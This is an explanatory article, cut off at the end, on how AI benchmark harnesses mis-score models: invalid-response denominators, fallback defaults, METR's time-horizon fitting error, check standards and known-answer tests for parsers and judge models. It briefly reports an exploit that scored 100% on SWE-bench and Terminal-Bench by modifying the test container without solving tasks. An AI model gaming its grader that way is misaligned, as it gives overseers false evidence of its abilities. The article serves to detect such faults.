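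The developers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the calibration experiments. According to Terminal-Bench, they ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that did not affect the final results. This seems to be the opposite baseline from Anthropic's. Anthropic's limit of three times the recommended resources kept scores close to those under strict enforcement, while the limits in version 4.0 should keep scores close to those with ample resources. On version 2.0, the two approaches would have given scores almost 4 points apart.

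Version 4.0 also gives agents eight hours for every task, which leading models rarely or never use up. Version 4.0 produced fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but the new limits may not be the only reason, because the developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Most of the remaining errors were refusals or outputs that exceeded the token limit.

One model, Claude Sonnet 5, still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit in its leaderboard run. It used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The developers had not switched on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and they think it might have helped.

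Version numbers now show what evaluators need to do after each update. If the first number changes, they must run the trials again, because the tasks, the prompts or the agent's environment have changed. If the second changes, they need only regrade the stored results, and if the third changes, they can reuse the old scores. A new memory or time limit always changes the first number, even when it only removes a fault, because evaluators can't tell from a transcript that ends in a crash whether the agent would have solved the task.

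## From item scores to the published number

After marking every trial, the harness has to turn the marks into one figure. The result depends on how the harness handles missing marks and combines tasks, and sometimes on a statistical model fitted to the marks. A mistake here can change the published number even if every mark is correct.

### Invalid responses and the denominator

When a cut-off output or a strict parser leaves no gradable answer, a harness can count the response as wrong, drop it from the total, ask the model again or fill in a default score. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the harness gets gradable answers to 800, of which 600 are correct. The score is 60% if the harness counts the other 200 as wrong and 75% if it drops them.

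| Rule for the other 200 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Drop | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Ask again; 75 turn out correct | 675 / 1,000 | 67.5% |
| Default: credit for guessing among four options | 650 / 1,000 | 65% |
| Default: correct | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |

Apart from asking again, these rules are all versions of one formula. If v is the share of valid responses, a is the accuracy among them and d is the mark for each invalid response, then

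score = v × a + (1 − v) × d

Counting invalid responses as wrong sets d to zero. Dropping them is the same as setting d to a, which assumes the model is as accurate on the missing items as on the rest. If the missing items are harder, as with truncated outputs, the score will be too high.

Asking the model again replaces an assumption with new data, but it favours unreliable models, because a model that often gives unusable answers gets extra attempts and the harness keeps only the ones that worked. If the model caused the failures, its users will run into them too, so an evaluator who retries should also publish the share of first attempts that failed.

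One task in CTI-Bench, a benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, asks models to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. The task's code excludes invalid responses from the score. Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 gave only two parseable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so the model scored 100.0%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. In the researchers' own harness, which also standardises the prompt and the extraction, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. Two answers are too few for a sensible estimate, whichever denominator is used.

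A perfect score on a hard task looks odd, but the same fault was harder to notice in AthenaBench, where models rate the severity of vulnerabilities using a standard code, the CVSS vector. The benchmark averages how far a model's ratings deviate from the correct ones and converts the result to a percentage. Its code leaves out of the average any vector it cannot parse, which affected nine of the ten models. Berriche and colleagues rescored the same outputs, giving each unreadable vector the maximum deviation. The nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 percentage points and by as much as 85.4.

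The maximum deviation is a harsh penalty, because a model that always guessed a middling severity would do better. The falls therefore probably overstate how much the missing answers had inflated the scores. But if the maximum deviation corresponds to a score of zero, a fall of 55.9 points still means that at least 55.9% of the answers were unreadable.

### Combining tasks

Two percentages can look comparable even when their denominators differ. Gemma-4 scored 100.0% on the CTI-Bench task, which drops invalid responses from the denominator, and 9.5% on SecEval, which keeps them. In the common harness, it scored 70.9% on the CTI-Bench task and 78.3% on SecEval, so its CTI-Bench score went from 90.5 points above its SecEval score to 7.4 points below it. A reader who saw only the original scores might conclude that the model understands software weaknesses but knows little else about security.

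Benchmarks also differ in what earns credit. When models have to name the group behind a cyberattack, some scoring rules accept an alias or a related group and others do not. Berriche and colleagues found that this could change a model's score by up to 70 points. The direction of the scale can differ too. CTI-Bench publishes the average deviation for its severity task, where lower is better, while AthenaBench publishes a percentage, where higher is better. A script that averages the two without converting one of them would give a model a higher score for larger errors on CTI-Bench.

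Averaging is itself a choice, and Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue in *Position* that a mean can hide a serious weakness. They compare it with a rule that ranks each model by its lowest score. On HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with 54 models and ten tests, the two rules produced top fives with no model in common. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests' different scales. The lowest scores tend to come from a translation test that measures overlap with a reference translation, where top models score about 0.26, while most of the other tests measure the share of correct answers. Ranking by the lowest score may therefore be nearly the same as ranking by translation alone.

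### Defaults that conceal a failure

Programmers often add a default value so that one bad response does not stop a long run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case where such a default made a broken judge look better than a working one.

The judge model rated the quality of codebases from 1 to 5, and Wahi measured its error as the average distance from reference ratings. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept whichever version had the smallest error. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with none of the expected ratings. The parser caught the resulting errors and recorded a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system chose the instructions without the rubric.

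On a five-point scale, a constant score of 3 is wrong by at most two points. The original judge gave scattered 4s and 5s, and a 5 for a codebase that deserves a 1 is wrong by four. Comparing each candidate with a rule that always gives 3 would have exposed the fault, because the faulty candidate would have had exactly the same error as the rule.

Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the problem. This is hard to reconcile with a table in the same work, which lists the incident among those that automatic checks stopped.

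The opposite happened when another rewrite asked for a list of findings instead of a single structured object. The model returned a list with correct classifications, but the scoring script crashed on it. Depending on how the harness handled the crash, the run either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0%, and the system discarded a good change.

A default can corrupt the answer key as well. In Wahi's contract-review tests, the code that imported human decisions labelled a clause as compliant if it didn't find a particular string, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses therefore lost marks, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

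Gilda and Gilda built a 3,700-line harness to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks, with a client in Python and a server in Go. They found that a default value on one side masked the verdict that the other side had computed, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success.

As a simple example of such a bug, suppose a function that stores results assumes success unless it receives a field called `passed`, and the other program sends its verdict in a field called `success`. Each program does what it was written to do, but the function records every script as a success, so a test that submits only working scripts gets the right result. Gilda and Gilda report that unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output all missed their bug, and that they found it only through a forensic analysis of the database. They do not report how much it changed any agent's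 score.

### METR's time-horizon model

Some published numbers come from a fitted curve, and the fitting can introduce errors of its own. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in the fit that had affected its estimates.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) adapts a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The paper instead measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so a model's ability can be expressed in minutes or hours.

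For each AI model, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is one half. A large β means that success falls steeply as tasks get longer, and a small β means that it falls gradually. The same curve gives the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time:

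80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts every task eight times. The fitting program looks for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. In symbols, it maximises

L = Σ w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

where S is the model's observed success rate on a task. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the family's size, which stops a large family from dominating the result.

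### The mistaken penalty

Until 3 March 2026, the program did something slightly different. As METR explains in a technical note, it maximised

C × L − β²

with C set to 10. Subtracting β² penalises steep slopes. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it to prevent extreme estimates when data are scarce. METR had no good reason to pull the slope towards zero, and the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. The corrected program keeps the term but sets C to 100,000, so the data outweigh the penalty almost completely.

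The penalty contains only β, but it also raised the 50% time horizons (h) of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. With or without the penalty, the best h must make the weighted average of the predicted success rates across the suite equal the weighted average of the observed ones, so h shifts when the penalty changes β.

A shallower curve predicts fewer successes on tasks shorter than h and more on tasks longer than h. For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than h, so flattening the curve makes the predicted average too low, and the program raises h to compensate. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than h, so the predicted average becomes too high and the program lowers h.

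An invented suite of seven equally weighted tasks shows the size of the effect. The tasks take a person from 15 minutes to 16 hours, each twice as long as the one before. Three AI models each have a true slope of 1.44, so their odds of success fall by a factor of 2.7 each time the length doubles. Suppose the penalty reduces the fitted slope by 20%, to 1.15.

| True 50% horizon | Fitted 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
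|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 27 min | 11 min | 8 min |
| 2 h | 2 h | 46 min | 36 min |
| 8 h | 8 h 55 min | 3 h 4 min | 2 h 41 min |

The model in the middle keeps its 50% horizon because equal numbers of tasks lie on either side of it. All three 80% horizons fall, and the weakest model's falls by the largest proportion. METR describes the same pattern in its real results: models between the extremes changed less, and 80% horizons had generally been too low, more so for earlier models.

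### How much the correction mattered

The correction reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, has a corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR also tried other changes to the analysis, most of which are judgement calls rather than corrections of mistakes. The table gives their approximate effects on recent models.

| Source of difference | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
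|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | down by up to 20% |
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Other reasonable curves | down by up to 35% |
| Using only private tasks | Opus 4.6 down 40%; generally within 5–10% |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | down about 30%, but possibly 0–60% |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | down 10–15% |
| Removing the family weights or the shortest tasks | less than 10% |

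METR's confidence intervals cover the uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite. Before the correction, METR gave Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Even a 20% reduction would leave an estimate of 256 minutes, well within that interval.

By that comparison, the mistake was small relative to the other uncertainty, but the interval did not account for it. METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the existing data and refits the curve each time. Every fit used the same penalty, so the spread of the results could not reveal the error.

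The error also made progress look faster than it was, because it raised the estimates for strong recent models and lowered those for weak older ones. The largest corrections, reductions of 20%, undo a rise of 25%, which is about a third of a doubling. METR had estimated that time horizons since 2023 were doubling every 131 days, so these corrections amount to about six weeks of progress. That is small compared with the roughly ninetyfold growth in the horizon, from 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5.

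Opus 4.6's time-horizon estimate is especially sensitive to the choice of curve because few tasks are long enough to challenge the model. No task takes more than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the right-hand end of its curve. METR has warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it much shallower, which raises h. If a container crash or a parsing fault caused a strong model to fail some easy tasks, the harness could therefore report a longer time horizon.

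Giving all models the same slope reduces this problem. METR tested the alternatives by removing one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The predictions were most accurate with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reached the same conclusion with different tests, in which the shared slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. Based on METR's figures, a shared slope would give Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

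Nguyen and Fithian also question the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. When they fitted a flexible curve instead, difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one would then be much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The shared slope and the flexible curve are improvements to the model, whereas removing the penalty made the program match METR's existing description of it.

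### How METR noticed the mistake

METR has not explained how it noticed the error, either in its technical note, in the update log on its time-horizon page or in its *Progress Report* (2026), which lists the correction among its publications. The update came 11 days after METR added Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. An unusually high estimate may have prompted METR to look more closely, but the timing is the only evidence for that. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so someone outside the organisation could also have found the penalty.

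Testing the curve's predictions would probably not have revealed it. In METR's comparison, the original fit with the penalty and the corrected fit predicted the missing families about equally well. Two curves can make similar predictions for the tasks in the suite and still cross 50% at noticeably different lengths, especially for a model whose 50% point is near the longest tasks in the suite.

### Testing the analysis on simulated data

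Nobody knows a real AI model's true time horizon, so an evaluator can test the analysis code by choosing horizons for invented models, simulating their results and running the code on those results. If the code returns different horizons from the ones chosen, it needs checking.

The simplest version uses no randomness. The evaluator takes the suite's real task lengths and family weights, chooses h and β for an invented model, and calculates p for every task. The evaluator then enters these probabilities into the program in place of the observed success rates. Without a penalty, L reaches its maximum at the chosen h and β, so the program should return both values, apart from rounding. With the penalty, it would return a slope that is too shallow. The table of three invented models shows results such a test might produce.

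The test has to include weak and strong models. An evaluator who simulated only the model with a 2-hour horizon, and checked only that horizon, would have seen a perfect result despite the faulty slope. Also checking β and the 80% horizon would have exposed the fault even with that one model.

A fuller version adds chance:

1. Choose h and β for an invented model.
2. For every task, draw eight successes or failures with probability p.
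3. Run the complete analysis and record the estimated horizon.
4. Repeat with new random draws, then compare the average estimate with the chosen h.

More repetitions let the test detect smaller errors. A 95% interval of a factor of 2 in either direction corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Because the errors are proportional, the calculation averages the logarithm of the horizon. Over 400 simulated datasets, the standard error of that average is 0.5 / √400, or 0.025 doublings, which is less than 2%. The 11% error in the strongest invented model is 0.156 doublings, about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only one simulated dataset, random variation could easily hide an error of that size.

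This version can also test the confidence intervals. If the program calculates a 95% interval for each dataset, about 95% of the intervals should contain the chosen h. A much lower share would mean the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

Passing these tests shows that the program fits METR's statistical model correctly, but not that the statistical model describes real AI systems. The standard curve implies that AI systems almost always succeed on very short tasks, but real systems sometimes fail them. To find out how much this matters, the evaluator can generate data with a small chance of failure on every task, however easy, and then fit the standard curve. The difference between the estimated horizon and the one chosen to generate the data measures the error caused by the wrong assumption.

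METR has also used simulation to study errors in task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR added more random error to the lengths, refitted the curve and measured how the time horizon changed, then extrapolated backwards to lengths with no error. This reduced the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The uncertainty is large, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The method starts from real results, whose true horizon is unknown, so it could not have revealed the mistaken penalty.

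## Check standards: running cases whose correct score is known

Evaluators can test curve-fitting code on simulated models because they chose the correct results in advance. A known-answer test applies the same idea to the rest of a harness. The evaluator runs an input whose correct score is already known and checks whether the harness returns that score. Measurement laboratories do something similar with a check standard, a stable object they measure repeatedly to find out whether an instrument has changed.

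### How laboratories use check standards

A laboratory that weighs customers' parts may not notice a fault in its balance, because every part is different and nobody knows its mass beforehand. The laboratory therefore keeps one object and weighs it regularly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this routine in its *NIST/SEMATECH e-Handbook of Statistical Methods* (Heckert, Filliben and colleagues, 2002). According to the handbook's chapter *Measurement Process Characterization*, the object must closely resemble the normal workload in material and shape, and should ideally come from it. The laboratory must also measure it in the usual way, so if customers receive the average of two weighings, each check reading should be an average of two as well.

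The baseline is the average of past readings, and NIST asks for at least 100 of them. For high-precision work, the laboratory measures the check standard with every batch if possible, and at least once a day. It plots the readings over time and records the instrument, operator and conditions for each one.

If a reading is too far from the baseline, the laboratory first repeats the measurement, because the cause may be chance or a mistake. In high-precision work, it also measures the customers' items again, since the same fault may have affected those measurements. A gradual drift in recent readings suggests the instrument needs repair. If the laboratory can't restore the old baseline, it calculates a new one from recent data.

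The laboratory never needs to know the object's true mass, so this routine can't reveal a constant error like the kitchen scale's 30 grams. NIST warns that if a process is badly calibrated, these checks guarantee only that its measurements are comparable with each other. To find and correct a constant error, the laboratory has to calibrate the instrument by comparing it with a reference standard of established value.

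The standards organisation ASTM, in *Revision of D6299-22e1 Standard Practice for Applying Statistical Quality Assurance*, prefers check standards that have an accepted reference value, from certification or from tests by many different organisations. It warns that laboratories with the same parent organisation may share a bias. A check standard with a sound reference value can reveal a constant error as well as a change in results.

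Harnesses need reference values too, because many of their faults are present from the first run. RedSage-Bench's stop sequence was part of the official setup, so a stable score from month to month would not have been evidence that the harness worked.

### Stored transcripts with verified verdicts

One way to build a known-answer test is to save a set of real outputs and have people decide how the harness should mark each one. After every change to the code, the harness marks the whole set again, and someone investigates any mark that differs from the people's decision. This tests the parser, the grader and the aggregation. If the grader inspects files or a database, the stored case has to include those too.

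The table lists cases that would have exposed faults described earlier.

| Stored case | Correct treatment | Fault it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| `#### $18`, where the key is 18 | correct | GSM8K's strict filter |
| "I can determine that...", followed by a choice of B | read as B | The pattern that took "I" as the answer |
| 96.12, where the key is 96.124991… | correct | CORE-Bench's exact comparison |
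| An error message from the hosting service | invalid | SecEval's search for letters in error messages |
| 600 correct answers and 400 unreadable ones | 60% | CTI-Bench's denominator |
| A script that failed | failure | The default that recorded failures as successes |

In their audit, Berriche and colleagues found other faults that scoring a few stored outputs would have revealed. SECURE, one of the eight benchmarks, takes the first answer letter it finds in a response. The model Primus-Merged tends to explain instead of giving a letter, and it scored 48 points below comparable models. CTI-Bench's severity task asks for the rating on the last line, but its parser takes the last rating anywhere in the response. Among responses where at least one of these two rules found a rating, the rules gave different results for 30.4% overall and 96.5% of Primus-Merged's.

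The set should also include unreadable verdicts from judge models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Debate seemed to raise accuracy by up to 31.7 points. But when the code couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it counted it as a vote for answer A, and it didn't record how often this happened. The researchers therefore do not attribute the improvement to debate. A test case with one garbled verdict, whose correct result is "invalid", would have exposed this rule before the experiment began.

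Another reason to keep the set is that repairs can introduce new faults. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own code for testing safety benchmarks. One parser could read only 44% of a model's answers to TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong. While repairing a different fault, the researchers introduced a new one. The repaired scorer retrieved the probabilities of only the model's most likely next words, and if the answer words were not among them, it treated them all as impossible. Measured differences between prompts then fell to exactly zero. The researchers noticed only because they inspected the raw probabilities after the rerun, and they propose a test for this kind of fault.

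Stored transcripts can't reveal faults that arise before the output exists. They would not have shown that RedSage-Bench stopped Qwen3.6 at the first newline, that the prompts in Gringras's side test lacked answer options, or that a container ran out of memory.

### Scripted respondents

An evaluator can test more of the harness by replacing the model with a short program that receives the prompts and responds by a fixed rule. The table gives the scores a correct harness should report for 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions if it counts invalid responses as wrong.

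| Scripted respondent | Correct score |
|---|---|
| Always answers correctly | 100% |
| Answers 600 questions correctly and leaves 400 blank | 60% |
| Answers nothing | 0% |
| Refuses every question | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 25%, within about 2.7 points in 95% of runs |

A respondent that leaves 400 questions blank and answers the rest correctly would score 100% on a harness that drops invalid responses. In a safety test, a respondent that always refuses should produce an attack success rate of zero, and one that returns nothing should produce only invalid responses. A grader that searches for refusal phrases would instead record every blank response as a successful attack.

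Random guessing can expose a faulty cache. If a respondent makes five independent random guesses on each four-option question, it should get at least one right on 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, of the questions. If the harness reuses the first guess, the share should be about 25%.

A respondent that always picks the first option is also useful. Li and colleagues found that a common version of TruthfulQA lists the correct options first, so a scorer that favours early positions gives inflated results. This respondent would score implausibly high until someone shuffled the options.

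If the respondent that always answers correctly looks up the answer key, it ignores the prompt and so can't detect faults in it. It would have scored 100% in Gringras's side test, where the prompts contained no options. A better version searches the prompt for the text of the correct option and returns the letter beside it, so it fails if the option is missing. Neither version can detect a wrong answer key.

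The respondent also has to use the same code as a real run. Li and colleagues changed the labels on answer options to see whether this affected scores. They updated one function that builds prompts, but the scorer built its own prompts in a separate file, so none of the label changes for TruthfulQA and BBQ reached it. A check of the updated function had suggested that almost all of them did.

A script that replaces the model usually also replaces the software that serves it, which applies token limits and stop sequences. The evaluator can make the script apply both and write several paragraphs of reasoning before each answer. On RedSage-Bench, such a script would have stopped at its first line break. It would still not have reproduced the SecEval failure, because only Microsoft's service rejected limits below 16 tokens.

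### Reference solutions and do-nothing agents

Developers of agent benchmarks already use two scripted respondents: one that carries out a reference solution, a stored set of steps that completes the task, and should pass, and one that does nothing and should normally fail. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task because it proves that the task is solvable and that the graders can accept a correct result. Running the reference solution also takes little compute. *AutoDataBench* (2026), in which AI agents write new tasks, gives the agents a command that runs a task's reference solution through its grader without calling a model.

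Several benchmarks from 2026 report such checks:

- *ContractBench* (2026) ran the reference solutions for its 33 tasks in ten variations each, and all 330 runs passed. The developers run them again as regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.
- *Anchor* (2026) has 300 tasks in Odoo, a business management program. The reference solution got full marks on all of them and the do-nothing run got zero on all of them. The do-nothing run is there to catch tasks that start out solved and graders that overlook missing work.
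- *TerminalWorld* (2026) admits a task only if the reference solution passes every test and doing nothing fails every test. An agent tries to repair the tests if they don't meet these conditions, and the developers discard the task if the repairs don't work.

TerminalWorld's rule would have excluded the τ-bench requests for which an idle agent gets credit. It would also exclude legitimate tasks where the right decision is to change nothing, so a benchmark that includes such tasks needs other evidence that the agent did some work, such as a correct explanation to the customer.

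A reference solution can pass on its developer's machine and fail elsewhere. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) needed trustworthy graders as a basis for comparison in *Veritas*, so they ran Terminal-Bench's reference solutions in their own environment. They attributed any failure to their setup and excluded the task. After this and their other checks, 33 tasks remained. Without this check, an evaluator could have blamed models for failing tasks that were impossible in that environment.

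A grader can pass both checks and still have serious faults. On CORE-Bench, a script that submits the full 96.124991… passes even though the grader rejects 96.12. On SWE-bench, the original repair uses the function name that its own tests require, so its passing doesn't show whether the tests would reject a correct repair that uses a different name. The checks establish that the grader accepts one correct answer and rejects one empty one, but most of the grading errors described earlier involve answers in between.

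Zhang and colleagues therefore add near misses. For SWE-bench Verified, they delete one added line from the correct repair, and for the terminal tasks, they cut the reference script short or corrupt one of its output files. They also remove a check from the grader and see whether any prepared attempt reveals that it is missing. If none does, the attempts are too weak to show that the check works.

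Near-miss cases don't test for deliberate cheating. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official tests ran in a container that the agent or its code could modify, and the harness accepted the test results as valid. To find this fault, an evaluator needs to run a scripted agent that attacks the grader.

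### A pinned open-weight model

Scripts don't test generation by a real model. An evaluator can test it by regularly running an open-weight model, with exactly the same weights each time, on a fixed set of items. The setup also includes the chat template, generation settings and serving software. Runs before and after a deliberate update to the serving software will measure the update's effect.

A model's name is not enough to identify its weights. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* that the name a hosting service reports does not verify which weights it is running. For some locally installed models, they recorded a hash of the model file instead.

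Nobody knows the correct score for a pinned model, so it is a check standard in NIST's sense. It can reveal that an update has changed a default, shortened the outputs or reduced the available memory. CyberMetric, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, shows how much a default can matter. Its paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released script makes the model always choose the most likely word. For Primus-Merged, switching between these settings changed the marks on 274 of 500 questions and moved the score by 40 points. If an update had made that switch, a pinned copy of Primus-Merged would have revealed it immediately. A different pinned model might not have, since the audit found the effect in only one of ten models.

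A fault that exists when the evaluator sets the baseline becomes part of the baseline. Running a pinned model would therefore have exposed the stop-sequence fault in RedSage-Bench only if the model wrote reasoning before its answer and someone questioned its score of zero. Running the model on the evaluator's own machines would also not have revealed the SecEval failure, because the requests would not have gone through the Azure service.

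The baseline also requires many runs. A hundred runs of a small model on 50 short questions produce only 5,000 responses, but a hundred runs of a long agent benchmark would be impractical for most evaluators. They would have to choose a few short tasks that use the same tools and containers as the rest of the benchmark.

### How many known cases are enough

Suppose a fault causes the harness to misgrade a share f of responses. The chance that it misgrades none of k randomly chosen known cases is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of detecting it is

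1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f at 3% and k at 100, this is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%.

| Share misgraded | 20 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 3% | 46% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of detecting a fault that affects a fraction f of cases, an evaluator needs to check about 3/f cases. Marking 100 short responses by hand takes a few hours and should detect most faults large enough to change a comparison between models. The number of cases needed rises quickly for smaller faults.

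The formula assumes that the known cases are a random sample of the responses the harness will grade. This assumption fails when a new model writes differently from the models that supplied the cases. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues counted the affected models for 11 of their 15 failure modes. Eight of the 11 affected only some of the ten models, and four of those eight affected just one.

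On GSM8K, the strict filter rejected correct answers that contained a dollar sign. This affected 336 of 1,000 outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, or about 34%. Ten randomly chosen outputs from that model would have had a 98% chance of including at least one such error, but even 1,000 outputs from a model that never writes dollar signs would have included none.

The set of known cases therefore has to grow whenever a model with a new style is evaluated. Before publishing a new model's score, someone should mark 20 or 30 of its outputs by hand and add them to the set. This follows NIST's rule that a check standard should resemble the workload, but here the workload keeps changing. Old cases are still worth keeping because they show whether a fix made for the new model has broken the grading of earlier ones.

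### Known-answer tests for judge models

Judge models need known cases as much as parsers do, and some correct verdicts follow from logic, such as a tie between two identical responses. Usami and colleagues gave two judges 102 such pairs under each of two sets of instructions, and neither judge ever preferred one copy. Zero errors in 102 cases is still consistent with an error rate f of up to 2.9% at 95% confidence, the value at which (1 − f)¹⁰² equals 5%.

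A judge that always declares a tie would also pass this test, so Usami and colleagues added a second test using pairs in which one response was better according to the source dataset. The two judges chose the better response in 82% and 87% of pairs with neutral instructions, but in only 59% and 79% with strict instructions.

In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B correctly declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical text but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons between identical blanks. Those 80 comparisons used only two prompts, one for each kind of blank, repeated 40 times each, so they are weak evidence about blanks in general. The result still justifies including blanks among the known cases, because failed requests often leave a harness with empty responses to grade.

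The nonprofit research institution RAND has built a more general tool. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that takes responses with known labels and rewrites them to make new test cases. Dev and colleagues released it in February 2026. Its tests fall into several groups:

- In the label-flip test, a model rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses.
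- Other tests change the layout, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter, all of which should leave the verdict unchanged.
- A stability test submits exact copies.
- For graded scales, the library generates responses intended to deserve each possible score.
- For agents, it edits a transcript so that the agent breaks a rule or meets the criteria.

A second model can check the rewritten cases, and people can accept, edit or reject them. Dev and colleagues tried the library on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the expected ones, averaged over the judges. FORTRESS tests misuse that threatens public safety, and PERSUADE consists of school essays with scores from 1 to 6.

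| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Changed layout (average of three tests) | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Reversed label | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout harm judges more than changes in wording. The figures support this for HarmBench but not for FORTRESS, where paraphrasing did more harm. On PERSUADE, judges matched the expected score less often for exact copies than for essays with a changed layout. Much of the error on PERSUADE probably occurs because a score on a six-point scale is hard to match exactly, whatever the layout.

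The results for reversed labels are more worrying. On FORTRESS, judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time, no better than chance. But each of these tests used about ten source items, and some of the altered versions, which GPT-4o mini wrote, may not have reversed the label as clearly as intended. A reviewer closely examined the edited agent transcripts, and 14 of the 16 meant to break a rule needed changes. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, then recognised 11 of the 16, and each of the other judges recognised 14, a difference too small to rank them.

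The library is more useful for finding weaknesses in a particular judge than for ranking judges. It tests the judge together with its prompt and criteria, so it would help find grading faults but not truncated outputs, missing answer options or a wrong denominator.

### Retired models and tuned harnesses

Companies retire hosted models, so an evaluator can't rely on one as a permanent check standard. A harness can still grade stored transcripts after the model that produced them is retired. Scripts and downloaded weights also remain available.

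The connection to a hosting service is harder to check. A harness could ask the current hosted model to copy a passage that runs over several lines and ends with a set answer. Any capable model can do this, so the correct output doesn't depend on which version the company offers. If the request uses the benchmark's own settings, the test should reveal a token limit that the service rejects, a stop sequence that cuts the output short, or a limit that the model's reasoning uses up.

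Providers also retire hosted judge models, and replacing a judge can change scores even when the responses stay the same. Yang and colleagues found that a Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters was 46% accurate on LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult comparisons, while one with 4 billion was 62% accurate. Before losing access to a judge, an evaluator should run it and its replacement on the same stored transcripts. The difference between their verdicts measures the effect of the switch, and the verified labels show which judge is more accurate.

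Tuning is a more serious problem. Harness authors naturally adjust a parser until it handles every known case, and a perfect result is then only weak evidence that it will handle unfamiliar responses. The detection formula no longer applies, because they have already removed every fault those cases could reveal. The cases are still useful as regression tests, for which Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100%.

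To estimate how many errors remain, someone has to mark cases that the harness's developers haven't seen. NIST describes a similar arrangement in which a client measures an object from a reference laboratory as a "blind" sample, without knowing its value. For a harness, a colleague could draw 100 responses at random from the latest run, mark them without looking at the harness's verdicts, and then compare the two sets of marks. Once the developers have used those responses to repair the code, the responses belong with the regression tests, and the next blind check needs a new sample.

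## Gauge studies: separating the model's variation from the harness's

Unlike a known-answer test, a gauge study doesn't require anyone to know the correct score beforehand. Several people or instruments measure the same objects repeatedly, and an analyst calculates how much of the variation comes from the objects and how much from the measuring. Factories call this a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, or gauge R&R. Applied to AI, it can reveal a harness fault that affects only some models.

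### The factory design

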